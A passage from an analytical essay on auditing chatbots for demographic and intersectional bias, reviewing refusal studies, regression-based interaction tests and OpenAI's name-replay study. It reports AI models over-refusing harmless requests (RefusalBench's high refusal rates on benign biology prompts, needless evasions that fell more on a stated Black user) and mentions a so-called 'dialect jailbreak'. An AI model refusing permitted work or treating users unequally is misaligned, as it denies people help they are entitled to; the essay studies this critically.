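These differences are tiny and could easily be chance. The reported averages for hedging are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that they are words per answer, not the rates per 100 words that the paper describes. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words in 30 answers to younger US-born men and 12 in 30 answers to older US-born women. The researchers compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for two models, or 224 comparisons, without correcting for multiple comparisons. About 11 would be expected to have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold even if identity had no effect, and the smallest p-value in the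 paper's tables of the largest gaps is 0.012. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues call the results exploratory. The study does show that an audit of refusals alone would have had nothing to compare.

### Stating an identity and sounding like one

Real users more often reveal who they are by how they write than by stating it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared these two kinds of signal. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In three conditions, they stated in the prompt that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In two others, they left out the biography and wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The control used Standard English with no biography.

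Qwen never refused. For Gemma, Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 refusals, but only 38 were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt:

| What the prompt revealed | Evasions | Approximate share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stated: Black | 630 | 28% |
| Stated: white or Singaporean | 848 for the two together | 19% |
| AAVE, nothing stated | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, nothing stated | 95 | 4% |
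| Singlish, nothing stated | 16 | 1% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity activates safety filters and that dialect bypasses them, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak". The table supports a narrower conclusion. Adding any biography raised evasions from 4% to about 19%, and stating that the user was Black raised them further. Without a biography, AAVE had slightly more evasions than Standard English. Only Singlish had clearly fewer.

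The evidence for safety filters is also thin. Asking for the full prompt is an understandable reaction to half a sentence, and 15 of the 38 outright refusals went to the user who said he was white. But needless questions still take up the user's time, and the Black user got more of them for the same sentences.

Answers to dialect prompts were also slightly more negative about the people described. For example, when the sentence was about the American politician Jesse Jackson Jr., users who stated that they were Black or Singaporean mostly got vague phrases about legal trouble, while those who wrote in dialect read about a conviction or prison. Haq and Saldías note that one could see this as less protection or as more honest information.

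### Why the results conflict

The four experiments on refusals differ in nearly every part of their design:

| Study | Identity cue | Request | What counts as a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | First-person biography | Multiple-choice questions | Choosing none of the options |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | The kind of person whose judgement the model must predict | Labelling texts | Opening with a listed phrase, such as "I cannot" or "no," |
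| Amiri-Margavi and colleagues | One-line self-description | Career advice | Matching rules for refusals, disclaimers and deflections |
| Haq and Saldías | One-line self-description, or dialect | Completing sentences on sensitive topics | Failing to complete the sentence, detected by keywords |

The type of request probably explains much of the disagreement, because refusal rates can't differ between groups if a model answers everything. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals of medical questions in nine languages and found rates of 0.44% for GPT-4o, 0.06% for the newer GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. A very low overall rate can still hide a problem in a small subgroup. If all of GPT-5.4's refusals fell on 1% of the prompts, the refusal rate for those prompts would be 6%.

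Sensitive fields are different. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models harmless biology research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of them and GPT-5.5 refused 58%, while 12 of the models refused less than 7%. Neither of these studies varied the user, but refusals are still common enough in some fields for large gaps between user groups to be possible.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, combined ideology, race, gender, age and education into 2,700 user biographies and put election survey questions to ten models. Every model with enough data shifted its stated position toward the ideology given in the biography, whether liberal or conservative. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education. So on contentious topics, the user's apparent identity can change the content of an answer, which a count of refusals wouldn't detect.

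The wording of a cue can matter more than the attribute it is meant to convey. In the MIT study, Llama 3 answered about 90% of science questions correctly for highly educated Americans with one set of biographies and 67% with another. The two sets would therefore give opposite impressions of how the model treats educated Americans when compared with the no-biography control. An auditor can reduce this problem by writing several versions of each biography and checking that any gap appears in all of them.

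The requested answer format can have an equally large effect. Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of offensiveness prompts that left the format open. These prompts were about a third of the total, so they account for nearly all of the model's 13.2% refusal rate. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues rank wording as the least important factor, which is true on average across models but not for this one. An audit that required a one-word label from this model would have found almost no effect of persona.

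The studies also define and detect refusals differently. *HealMed* counts only answers that explicitly decline and give no substantive information. By that standard, Gemma's refusals in the dialect study would drop from 1,743 to about 38. The dialect study used a broad definition, and its keyword search worked well for that definition. In a manual check of 504 answers, the search flagged no compliant answers and found 98.5% of the refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues didn't check their keyword search by hand. It could count ordinary answers as refusals, because "no," is on the keyword list and some of the prompts are yes-or-no questions that begin with "Would a".

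A judge model can recognise refusals that use unexpected words. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which studies whether models act differently when tested, the judge receives only the request and the answer, so the cue can't influence it. It counts an answer as a refusal if it gives no substantive help or only a safe alternative. Two judge models agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Hiding the cue is harder in an audit of identity because an answer may mention the user's village or job, and the judge may itself be biased by such details.

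How an auditor handles refusals after finding them can also change the result. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that tests which discard refusals before scoring the content for bias can't detect uneven refusals. Scoring refusals as answers can mislead too. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measures how far a model's position moves towards that of the apparent user. For Gemma on climate change, the slope is 0.20 if the audit leaves out refusals and 0.69 if it scores each refusal as a neutral answer. Most of Gemma's refusals were to sceptical users, so scoring them as neutral makes it look as if the model agreed with those users more. Reporting refusals separately from the content of answers avoids both problems.

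A model can also refuse two groups equally often but give one of them less help. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 borderline requests from 280 named users, some of them well-known AI researchers. On average, the model refused those researchers outright about as often as it refused ordinary users. But compared with ordinary users, it was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat a request as suspicious when it came from Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character, and 14 points more likely when it came from Emily Bender, a linguist. It also gave Bender substantive help 13 points less often. These are effects of individual reputation, and a run on another model, GLM-5.2, found no significant differences in suspicion between individuals. For audits of demographic groups, the study suggests measuring how much help an answer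 gives as well as whether it is a refusal.

### Refusals that depend on the group a request targets

Another kind of experiment leaves the user unidentified and changes the group the request is about. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for an article claiming that some group doesn't deserve an education. They filled them in with the names of 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

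A high refusal rate here means that the model more often declines to produce abuse about a group, whereas in the experiments on users it means that the group gets less help. The models refused most often when the target was Jewish, Muslim, Mexican or transgender, and less often when the target was men, Americans or Taoists, although GPT-4o showed no significant differences by gender. An auditor who mixed the two kinds of experiment could mistake extra protection of a group for worse service to its members.

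Khorramrouz and Levy also tested combined groups, such as Mexican men, but only 24 of the 545 possible pairs. When the models often protected one group and rarely protected the other, the refusal rate for the combination was usually close to that of the more protected group. Adding a transgender identity to a religion or nationality often raised the rate considerably, and for GPT-4o some combinations had higher rates than transgender people alone. Combinations of two highly protected groups usually had a rate between those of the two groups. The rates for single groups therefore do not reliably predict the rates for combinations.

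Khorramrouz and Levy first classified the answers by keyword, which identified about 72% of them as full refusals. They then had each model sort its own remaining answers into full refusals, partial refusals and compliance. A partial refusal fulfils the harmful request but adds a disclaimer or an ethical warning. Compared with human labels, the method had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 98.4% for full refusals, but only 55.9% for partial refusals and 53.5% for compliance. The differences in full refusals are therefore much more trustworthy than any differences in how often the models added a warning.

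Whether a model refuses a question about an image can depend on the person pictured. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about photographs. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% for any group. Many of Qwen2-VL's refusals were disclaimers about not judging people by appearance, so it applied this caution more to some groups than to others. If the person pictured is the user, such a gap means that users from different groups get different service, but the picture alone doesn't show whether that person is the user.

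## Experiments that separate combined effects from added ones

Suppose a model treats Muslim women worse than it treats either Muslims or women in general. The combination may have an effect that neither attribute has alone, which is called an *interaction*. Or each attribute may bring its usual penalty, so that Muslim women get both. Many audits of language models can't distinguish these cases, because they report intersectional bias whenever a combination fares worse than each of its parts.

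Rahul and colleagues show the problem with a small example. A model rates described people on anxiety and depression, and the reference is a Hindu man. The model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add, a Muslim woman's distance from the reference is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. That is farther than either identity alone, so the usual criterion flags Muslim women even though the two identities don't interact. The mistake is easier to see with a single outcome. If two attributes raise a chatbot's refusal rate by 3 and 4 points and their effects add, having both raises it by 7, which is more than either does alone.

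Crenshaw described the intersectional experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". To test that claim, an auditor has to compare the combined effect of racism and sexism with the sum of their separate effects.

### When added effects look like an interaction

Let $u$ and $v$ be the shifts in a model's average answers that go with two attribute values, measured from the population average, and let $u$ be at least as long as $v$. If the effects add, the combination shifts by $u+v$. The usual criterion flags it when $u+v$ is longer than $u$. Since

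$$\|u+v\|^2-\|u\|^2=\|v\|^2+2\,u\cdot v,$$

this happens exactly when $u\cdot v>-\tfrac12\|v\|^2$. Perpendicular shifts always meet this condition, because their product is zero. Two shifts of equal length meet it whenever the angle between them is below 120 degrees. With a single outcome, the criterion flags every additive combination whose two effects have the same sign.

Many audits test significance by shuffling the identity labels among the described people and checking whether the real result is more extreme than the shuffled ones. A significant result doesn't show that attributes interact, because shuffling shows what the answers would look like if identity had no effect at all. Real models react to single attributes, so a combination can easily give a more extreme result than the shuffled data without any interaction.

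### The Additive Intersectional Screen

Rahul and colleagues propose a test with the sum as its baseline, which they call the Additive Intersectional Screen. They apply it to pairs of attribute values, such as "transgender" and "queer", in four steps:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the answers about each persona from all six attributes, with a coefficient for every value and no interaction terms.
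2. For each pair of values, average the residuals (actual minus predicted answers) of the personas who have both. The length of this average is the pair's distance from its additive prediction.
3. Build 2,000 artificial datasets without interactions. Each one keeps every persona's predicted answers but flips the sign of the persona's residuals at random. Refit the regression and recompute the distances every time.
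4. Standardise the distances, since small subgroups vary more by chance, and record the largest one in each artificial dataset. Flag a pair if its real distance exceeds 95% of these maxima.

An interaction shifts the residuals of a subgroup's members in the same direction. The random flips reverse about half of these residuals, which cancels out the interaction but leaves the single-attribute effects in the predicted answers. Because the threshold comes from the largest distance over all pairs, the family-wise error rate should be about 5%.

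The regression includes all six attributes because, with only two, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction if a subgroup happened to contain unusually many poor personas.

The regression search described earlier finds nothing in the race and gender example of Kearns and colleagues. The screen instead checks what the regression leaves unexplained, which for Black women is a shortfall of 50 points.

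### Tests on data with known interactions

To find out how often each method is wrong, Rahul and colleagues built 150 synthetic datasets from three models' real answers. They kept the effect of every single attribute and removed all interactions, so any flag among the 738 subgroups was false. They then planted interactions of known size and counted how many each method recovered:

| Method | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
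|---|---|---|---|
| Usual criterion, shuffled labels | 100% | 66.1 | 48% |
| Usual criterion, sign flips | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% |
| Additive Intersectional Screen | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% |

Replacing the shuffled labels with sign flips removes nearly all the false flags. But the usual criterion still misses most interactions because it measures distance from the population average, which an interaction at a right angle to the combined shift hardly changes. When Rahul and colleagues planted large interactions at a right angle to the shift, the usual criterion detected 35% of them and the screen detected 97%. When the interaction pointed along the shift, the two performed about equally well.

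The 84% somewhat overstates the screen's performance, because the planted pattern copied interactions that the screen itself had found in real answers and was therefore one it detects well. A more ordinary method, a regression with an interaction term for each outcome and standard errors that allow for unequal noise, found 76% with about as many false alarms. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using an additive baseline, and an auditor could get much of it with standard software. When the whole interaction was in a single questionnaire item, the regression found 97% and the screen only 53%, though nearly half of the regression's flags were false.

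The error control is weaker on realistic answers, which are whole numbers on a short scale. Suppose a persona's underlying score is 2.2, two attributes each add 0.2, and scores above 2.5 round up to 3. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The recorded answers therefore show an interaction even though the underlying effects are purely additive. On rounded data with nothing planted, the screen falsely flagged at least one subgroup in 20% of datasets, not counting subgroups where rounding alone creates a detectable interaction. Counting those as false raises the rate to 40%, which is the correct figure under a literal reading of the study's preregistration. The published alternatives did worse, with false flags in 73% to 100% of datasets.

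Rounding is one example of how effects can add on one scale and interact on another. Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of requests from most users, and each of two attributes doubles that rate. If the effects multiply, users with both attributes face a rate of 8%. Adding the effects predicts only 6%, so the additive scale shows an interaction of 2 points where the multiplicative scale shows none. An auditor of refusals should therefore check both scales when rates are low. In the MIT experiment described earlier, Claude 3 Opus's refusals to less educated foreign users show a clear interaction on both scales. Adding the separate effects predicts a rate of 3.4%, and multiplying them predicts almost the same, far below the actual 10.9%.

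### The audit of 13 models

Rahul and colleagues then applied the screen to 13 open models' answers about 10,000 invented Indian personas, summarised as scores on nine traits such as extraversion and anxiety. It flagged an average of 22 of the 738 subgroups per model, or 3.0%. The usual criterion with shuffled labels flagged 52, or 7.1%, and only about nine subgroups per model appeared on both lists. The usual criterion had flagged 66 subgroups in data with no interactions, so its 52 flags here are not evidence of interactions.

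The strongest interactions in every model involved gender identity and sexual orientation. The 12 subgroups that combine these attributes made up less than 2% of those tested but received a third of the flags. Some flags may reflect confusion about the labels, because assigning attributes independently produces contradictory personas, such as a man described as lesbian. But the most consistent findings, such as the one for queer transgender people, don't have this problem.

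The effects were small in practical terms. A typical model gave queer transgender personas 0.28 points less anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, than would be expected from adding the separate effects of the two labels. The direction also depended on the prompt's wording. Of the 12 models that Rahul and colleagues retested, seven showed the reduction with the original prompts, five with the first rewording and one with the second. Only about half of the flagged subgroups were significant again in a fresh sample of personas. Roughly where the interactions occur is therefore much better established than their direction or any single flagged subgroup.

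As a further check, the researchers wrote counterfactual prompts in sets of four. In each set, one version of a persona had neither of two labels, two versions had one label each, and the last had both. The interaction is the effect of adding the second label when the first is present, minus its effect when the first is absent. The interaction between "transgender" and "queer" appeared in all 13 models and was about five times as large as the interaction between minor changes in age and class, which the researchers used for comparison.

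The sets of four also revealed an interaction that the main audit had missed. Changing a rich Brahmin into a poor working-class Dalit had an effect beyond the sum of the two separate changes, and this extra effect was larger than the yardstick in 12 of the 13 models. The main audit had skipped 47 combinations of caste and class because each had fewer than 50 personas. Targeted prompts are the better tool for small subgroups that an auditor already has reason to worry about.

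The screen can miss interactions, especially small ones. In the synthetic tests with five planted interactions, it found 95% of those as large as one standard deviation of the residuals, 52% of those half as large, and 2% of those a fifth as large. So the 3.0% doesn't measure the share of combinations in which attributes interact.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) report in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* that models rarely add the effects of two identities. They asked eight models to predict how demographic groups would answer questions from 15 rounds of a US survey by the Pew Research Center, and compared the predictions with the real answers. When a prompt named two identities, the model's errors usually resembled its errors for one of them alone. In 75% to 82% of cases, the errors for a single identity were a better match than the sum of the errors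 for both. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 78%. It would have been about 40% if the model had added the effects perfectly, and about 84% if it had ignored one identity entirely.

The two studies may be compatible. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compare prompts that name two identities with prompts that name one, so they can detect whether each label has less effect when there are more of them. Every persona in the Indian audit has six attributes. If having that many weakens all the labels to a similar degree, the additive regression fits the smaller effects and leaves little to flag as a combined effect. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it by varying the number of attributes in the Indian personas.

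The audit has other limits. The screen tests only pairs of attributes, so it can't detect the three-attribute classifier described earlier, whose acceptance rate is 50% for every pair of values. It did detect large effects that Rahul and colleagues planted in a single combination of three values, because these also shift the averages of the pairs. The personas represent only one country. Most importantly, the models were judging descriptions of people, not serving users, and Rahul and colleagues stress that the method doesn't measure harm.

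### Other searches for combined effects

Separating an interaction from added effects requires four measurements of the model's behaviour: with neither attribute, with each one alone and with both. Three other projects differ in how many of these measurements they include and how they use them.

*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) swaps words related to race, gender or body in existing texts, such as film reviews and court cases. It compares the model's classification of the original text with its classifications after each swap alone and after both together, and reports a hidden bias when only the double swap changes the result. It keeps the number of combinations manageable by using only three attributes, two at a time. Across 18 models, 14.61% of the double swaps changed the classification, and in 16.62% of those cases neither swap alone did.

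However, a hidden bias in this sense need not be an interaction. Suppose a model calls a review positive if its internal score is above 0.50. The original review scores 0.60, and each swap lowers the score by 0.07. Either swap alone leaves the score at 0.53, but both together lower it to 0.46, so the label flips only when both are made, even though their effects add exactly. When Rahul and colleagues applied the same rule to their sets of four, it flagged every pair of changes in every model, including the yardstick. It also flagged nearly every questionnaire item in simulated additive data.

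The tool uses a grammar check to reduce what Souani and colleagues call false positives, meaning badly formed test sentences. The check discards 97.58% of all the generated texts. The procedure does not estimate how many of the reported biases would occur by chance. Some valid sentences are also odd tests of intersectional bias. In one example, the tool changes "people" to "trans women" in one part of a review and "British moviegoers" to "Pakistani moviegoers" in another, so nobody in the text has both attributes. The change in the model's label is still a real failure on that text, so the tool is useful for finding inputs to fix.

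The benchmark ComFair, from October 2026, makes only two of the four measurements. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, started from test items about one attribute, such as religion or disability, and added an age, a gender, a race or several of these. To limit the combinations, they used only ten values across those three attributes, which produced 479,066 new items. For each of ten models, they counted how often an addition turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. For example, in a stereotype-recognition task, adding "Black" to items about gender turned 34% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's right answers wrong and 44% of its wrong answers right.

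These flips show that conclusions from single-attribute tests can be fragile, but they don't show an interaction. The benchmark compares gender alone with gender plus race but doesn't include the same item with race alone, so race could have the same effect whatever the gender. Zhang and colleagues ran each item once per model and didn't correct for the number of subgroups. Some rates are also based on very few cases. On one task, GPT-5-mini made so few errors that its correction rates of 67% and 100% probably come from about three wrong answers.

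The paper also checks whether any extra word would have the same effect, by inserting "standing" where the race would go. In five models, "Black" raised the average score by 0.102, "white" raised it by 0.025 and "standing" lowered it by 0.008. This is the right kind of control, but the numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results. One DeepSeek model gains 0.174 from "Black" in this check, but elsewhere in the paper its starting score on the same task is 0.967 out of a maximum of 1, which leaves room for a gain of only 0.033.

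Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities*, have the measurements needed to separate combined effects from added ones, but use them for something else. Their benchmark, WinoIdentity, tests whether a model can tell which of two workers a pronoun refers to, as in a sentence about a physician and a nurse. It combines 1,575 sentences, two pronouns, 26 descriptions (25 identity markers such as "poor" or "Muslim", plus a version with no marker) and three ways of placing the marker, giving 245,700 prompts. A model's confidence is the probability it gives the correct worker minus the probability it gives the other one.

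Khan and colleagues kept the number of subgroups to 50 by crossing each marker only with gender. The benchmark therefore does not cover combinations such as poor Muslims. Covering every pair of markers from different attributes, for both genders, would take about 2.6 million prompts. They acknowledge this combinatorial explosion and suggest testing random subsets.

Khan and colleagues' main measure is the largest difference in average confidence between any two subgroups of an attribute. For rich and poor men and women, it reached 0.40 in Mistral 7B. But the same model had a gap of 0.18 between men and women without any marker, and the measure doesn't separate that gap from the effect of wealth or from an interaction between the two. They could have tested for an interaction by checking whether "poor" lowers confidence more for women than for men. They used neutral words such as "relaxed"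 as a comparison and found a gap of 0.17. They report no correction for multiple tests. The largest difference also tends to grow with the number of subgroups, even if all the differences are noise, so race, with eight subgroups, is hard to compare with age, which has four.

### Does an additive disparity matter less?

Interactions can reasonably be treated as a separate and more urgent problem. Additive disparities show up in single-attribute audits, and a developer who removes the gap for each attribute also removes the combined gap. An interaction can remain after all those gaps are gone. It can also leave people without a legal remedy, as it did for the Black women who sued General Motors. An interaction also suggests that the model has learned something about the combination itself, such as a stereotype of young Muslim men, which may need a different fix.

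But each user experiences the total effect. Suppose ten independent attributes each apply to half of a chatbot's users, and each raises the refusal rate by 1 percentage point from a base of 1%. An audit that tolerates gaps of 2 points would pass every attribute. Users with all ten attributes would face a refusal rate of 11%, and the Additive Intersectional Screen would not flag this, because the effects add perfectly. Additive differences can also become large in real people's survey answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos find that the opinions of real demographic groups are close to the sum of their single-identity differences, yet the squared distance from the average American grows 2.5 times from groups defined by one identity to groups defined by three.

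An interaction can also benefit a subgroup. In the résumé experiment with GPT-3.5, white women scored 0.223 points above white men and Black men scored 0.303 below them. Adding these differences predicts −0.080 for Black women, but they scored 0.379 above white men. An auditor who ranked subgroups by the size of the interaction would list Black women near the top, even though they had the highest scores.

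I think the second argument is stronger when the question is who gets bad service. An additive disparity of 10 points harms a user exactly as much as an interaction of 10 points. The first argument is about diagnosis and repair, where the distinction matters a lot. The right baseline therefore depends on what the auditor wants to know:

| Aim of the audit | What to compare the subgroup with |
|---|---|
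| Find users who get worse service | The whole population, or the best-treated group |
| Show that single-attribute audits understate the worst treatment | The worst-treated of the subgroup's single attributes |
| Show that a combination has an effect of its own | The sum of its attributes' separate effects |
| Decide what to repair | The population first, then the sum |

The usual criterion is therefore a sensible way to answer the question in the second row, and is misleading only when an auditor presents the result as an interaction. The choice also affects which search to use. Linear regression works well for finding additive disparities, such as the one that builds up over ten attributes, but it can miss pure interactions completely. An auditor who wants to find both can run the regression, look for subgroups with high predicted refusal rates, and then search the residuals for disparities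 it missed.

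## Evidence from real conversations and missing user attributes

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose both the requests and the identities. Records of real conversations reflect the actual mix of users and requests, and show how identity comes up in practice, for example through a name on a CV, a turn of phrase or a question about a visa.

Records of real conversations can't show what the chatbot would have said to a different user. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1% of coding requests and 10% of medical requests, whoever asks. A group that sends 80% coding and 20% medical requests is refused 2.8% of the time, while a group that sends 40% coding and 60% medical requests is refused 6.4% of the time. This gap comes entirely from what the groups ask about, and it disappears if the auditor compares them within each type of request. But the raw gap still matters if the medical refusals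 are unnecessary, because they burden the second group more.

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed real conversations from users who had reported their own gender and age, data that few auditors have. They estimated how often companion chatbots respond to distressed users with advice, questions, validation and other kinds of reply. On Character.AI and Replika, these frequencies varied more with the topic of conversation than with the user's gender or age. Chu and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, and the samples are small. Only 47 Character.AI users remained after filtering, so dividing them by two genders and three age bands would leave about eight people per group. The users also chose which conversations to donate.

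### OpenAI's study of user names

A developer can avoid the confounding by replaying real requests with a different identity attached. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), using 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent in late 2023 and early January 2024. "First-person" fairness means fairness towards the user, rather than towards people the model ranks or describes.

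At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, either because its Memory feature had stored it or the user had entered it in a profile called Custom Instructions. The researchers took the first message of each conversation and generated new answers for users with different names. They couldn't replay whole conversations because a user's later messages depend on the chatbot's earlier answers. Each of the 350 names suggested a gender, and some also suggested that the user was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. The study covered six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

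GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers. When the researchers told it which group had received which answer, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They therefore withheld this information and asked which assignment of the two answers to the groups, if either, would be a harmful stereotype.

Eloundou and colleagues also had to allow for chance, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. One prompt asked for "ECE" projects, which ChatGPT took to mean either education or engineering. Suppose it picks each meaning half the time for everyone. In a quarter of pairs of one woman and one man, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype, and in another quarter the reverse will happen. They subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero here.

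The use of a language model also limited how many private chats people had to read. The researchers removed personal information from the prompts, had GPT-4o compute statistics over them, and reviewed its short descriptions before publishing any. They showed outside raters only prompts from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. On samples of these, GPT-4o agreed with the raters much better about gender than about race:

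| Stereotypes about | Correlation with average human rating | Pairs rated in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white users | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white users | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white users | 0.34 | 42% |

Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other developers were not substantially better than GPT-4o. For Hispanic users, though, Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of 0.69, twice GPT-4o's. Its correlations on the other three comparisons were close to GPT-4o's, but it agreed with people on the direction of only 46% of the pairs for Black and white users, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. An audit could reasonably use different judges for different groups.

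On random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. Rates were higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2% on story writing, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, with travel a slight exception, but the racial figures are less reliable because agreement with human raters was weaker. Gender stereotypes were most common in responses to users with white-sounding names and least common for those with Asian-sounding names. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality, such as accuracy or clarity. They also tested four models before reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, and found stereotype rates roughly 3 to 12 times higher than after it.

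For GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were also about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions. OpenAI published the message format for Custom Instructions so that outsiders could repeat the test, but outsiders could not exactly reproduce Memory. An outside audit of GPT-4o mini would therefore probably have found only about half the effect that Memory users experienced.

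The low averages are good evidence that names rarely caused blatant gender stereotyping in these models, but much weaker evidence about subgroups in general. The study covered two attributes and left out age, class and disability, among others. It also changed only the name and not the wording of the request, so it can't detect a reaction to dialect or imperfect English.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

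OpenAI still runs a much narrower version of this test. Its system card for GPT-5.6 describes just over 600 prompts, such as a request for a fairytale, that follow a greeting where the user gives a typically male or female name. GPT-4o is still the judge, and the description doesn't mention racial groups.

OpenAI tests for bias using prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of it, then divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. This makes the test efficient and sensitive to the problems GPT-4o mini had. But a newer model could have different weaknesses that these prompts don't reveal, and the factor of ten may not hold for it.

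Developers now also infer users' attributes to treat them differently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model applies stricter limits on topics such as sexual content and eating disorders when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18". An audit by age should find this difference, because OpenAI intends it. An auditor would want to know how often the prediction is wrong, and whether it mistakes adults for teenagers more often in some subgroups than in others.

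Outsiders can't answer such questions without data from the developer. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers disclose whom they serve, or at least release enough information for other researchers to find out.

### Situated interaction auditing

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) propose situated interaction auditing in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, as a common framework for studying how models treat their users. It sorts the signals in a message into names and other surface markers, writing style or dialect, and stated identity. Under this framework, auditors should keep the content of the request fixed, use signals that occur in real conversations, and test them separately and together. They should also measure several outcomes chosen in advance and, where possible, follow conversations over more than one turn.

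The paper's case study used prompts that the researchers wrote, because large public collections of conversations lack demographic labels. It gave three models 27 Spanish requests for advice, each starting with a Chilean name. One part compared 20 male and female names, and the other crossed gender with social status, using 118 full names.

Most effects were small and not statistically significant. The clearest were in advice about work, where GPT-4o mini's answers were 0.48 standard deviations more positive for people with high-status names. It used slightly more hedging words with people who had low-status names, and also more words of certainty such as "definitely". A judge model rated the answers to people with high-status names as somewhat more helpful.

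Among men, answers to users with high-status names had more complex sentences, by 0.69 standard deviations, but among women this difference wasn't significant. The helpfulness gap appeared only among women. A significant result for one gender and not the other doesn't show that the effect differs by gender, because that requires a direct test of the interaction.

The results also varied by model. Qwen-2.5 was more positive towards low-status names, and the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant differences in tone. The status comparison covered nine subject areas, three models and a dozen measures, which makes up to 324 tests, and about 16 of those would come out significant by chance. The difference in positivity for GPT-4o mini would probably remain significant after correcting for that many tests, but the differences in hedging and helpfulness would not.

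Even the strongest result may not be about status. The researchers varied the surnames but used only one first name for each combination of gender and status (Nayareth and Byron for low status, Agustina and Agustín for high), so the model could be reacting to those four names. Many of the low-status surnames are Mapuche, so ethnicity also varies with status. Abeliuk and colleagues accept this overlap as a feature of real names and recommend adding other signals when an auditor wants to isolate one attribute.

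### Guessing who the users are

Auditors who want to use real conversations rarely know the users' race, religion or disability. WildChat, a large public collection, gives each user's country, state and scrambled IP address. After filtering, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) kept about 2.5 million of its conversations from 1.8 million addresses, so most addresses offer little text for inferring the missing attributes. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that heavy users dominate WildChat, so its users aren't typical either.

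A language model can guess user attributes from text, but its accuracy depends on how openly the text states them. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 identified gender correctly in 93% of the Character.AI character descriptions that indicated one, and race or ethnicity in 88%. Real users reveal less than these descriptions of fictional characters do. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people reviewed attributes that a model had inferred about users. Of the 1,225 attributes they rejected or marked as uncertain, 54% were generalizations from narrow evidence, and another 16% came from confusing the user with the subject of the task. For example, a model might infer that someone is a nurse because they asked for a story about one.

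Errors add up when an audit combines attributes. Suppose a model infers each of two attributes correctly for 90% of users, and its errors are independent. It then gets both right for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of users. With five attributes the figure falls to 59%, and with ten to 35%. (If the errors aren't independent, the figure for two attributes can be anywhere from 80% to 90%.)

Inference errors affect small subgroups far more than 81% accuracy on two attributes suggests. Suppose 10% of users have each attribute, independently, so 1% have both. A model that infers each attribute with 90% accuracy, making independent errors, correctly labels 81% of this 1% as having both, or 0.81% of all users. But it labels 18% of users as having each attribute, half of them wrongly, and therefore labels 3.24% of users as having both. Only a quarter of the people in the inferred subgroup belong there. If the chatbot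 refuses 14% of requests from true members and 4% from everyone else, the refusal rate in the inferred subgroup will be 6.5%, so the measured gap will be 2.5 percentage points instead of 10.

This calculation assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to refusals. In practice they may be related, because a model that guesses from the text may rely on the topic. If it labels people who ask about pregnancy as women, comparing inferred women with inferred men partly compares pregnancy questions with other questions. The auditor then has the same confounding as before, and may also find gaps that don't exist.

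### What proxy groups can guarantee

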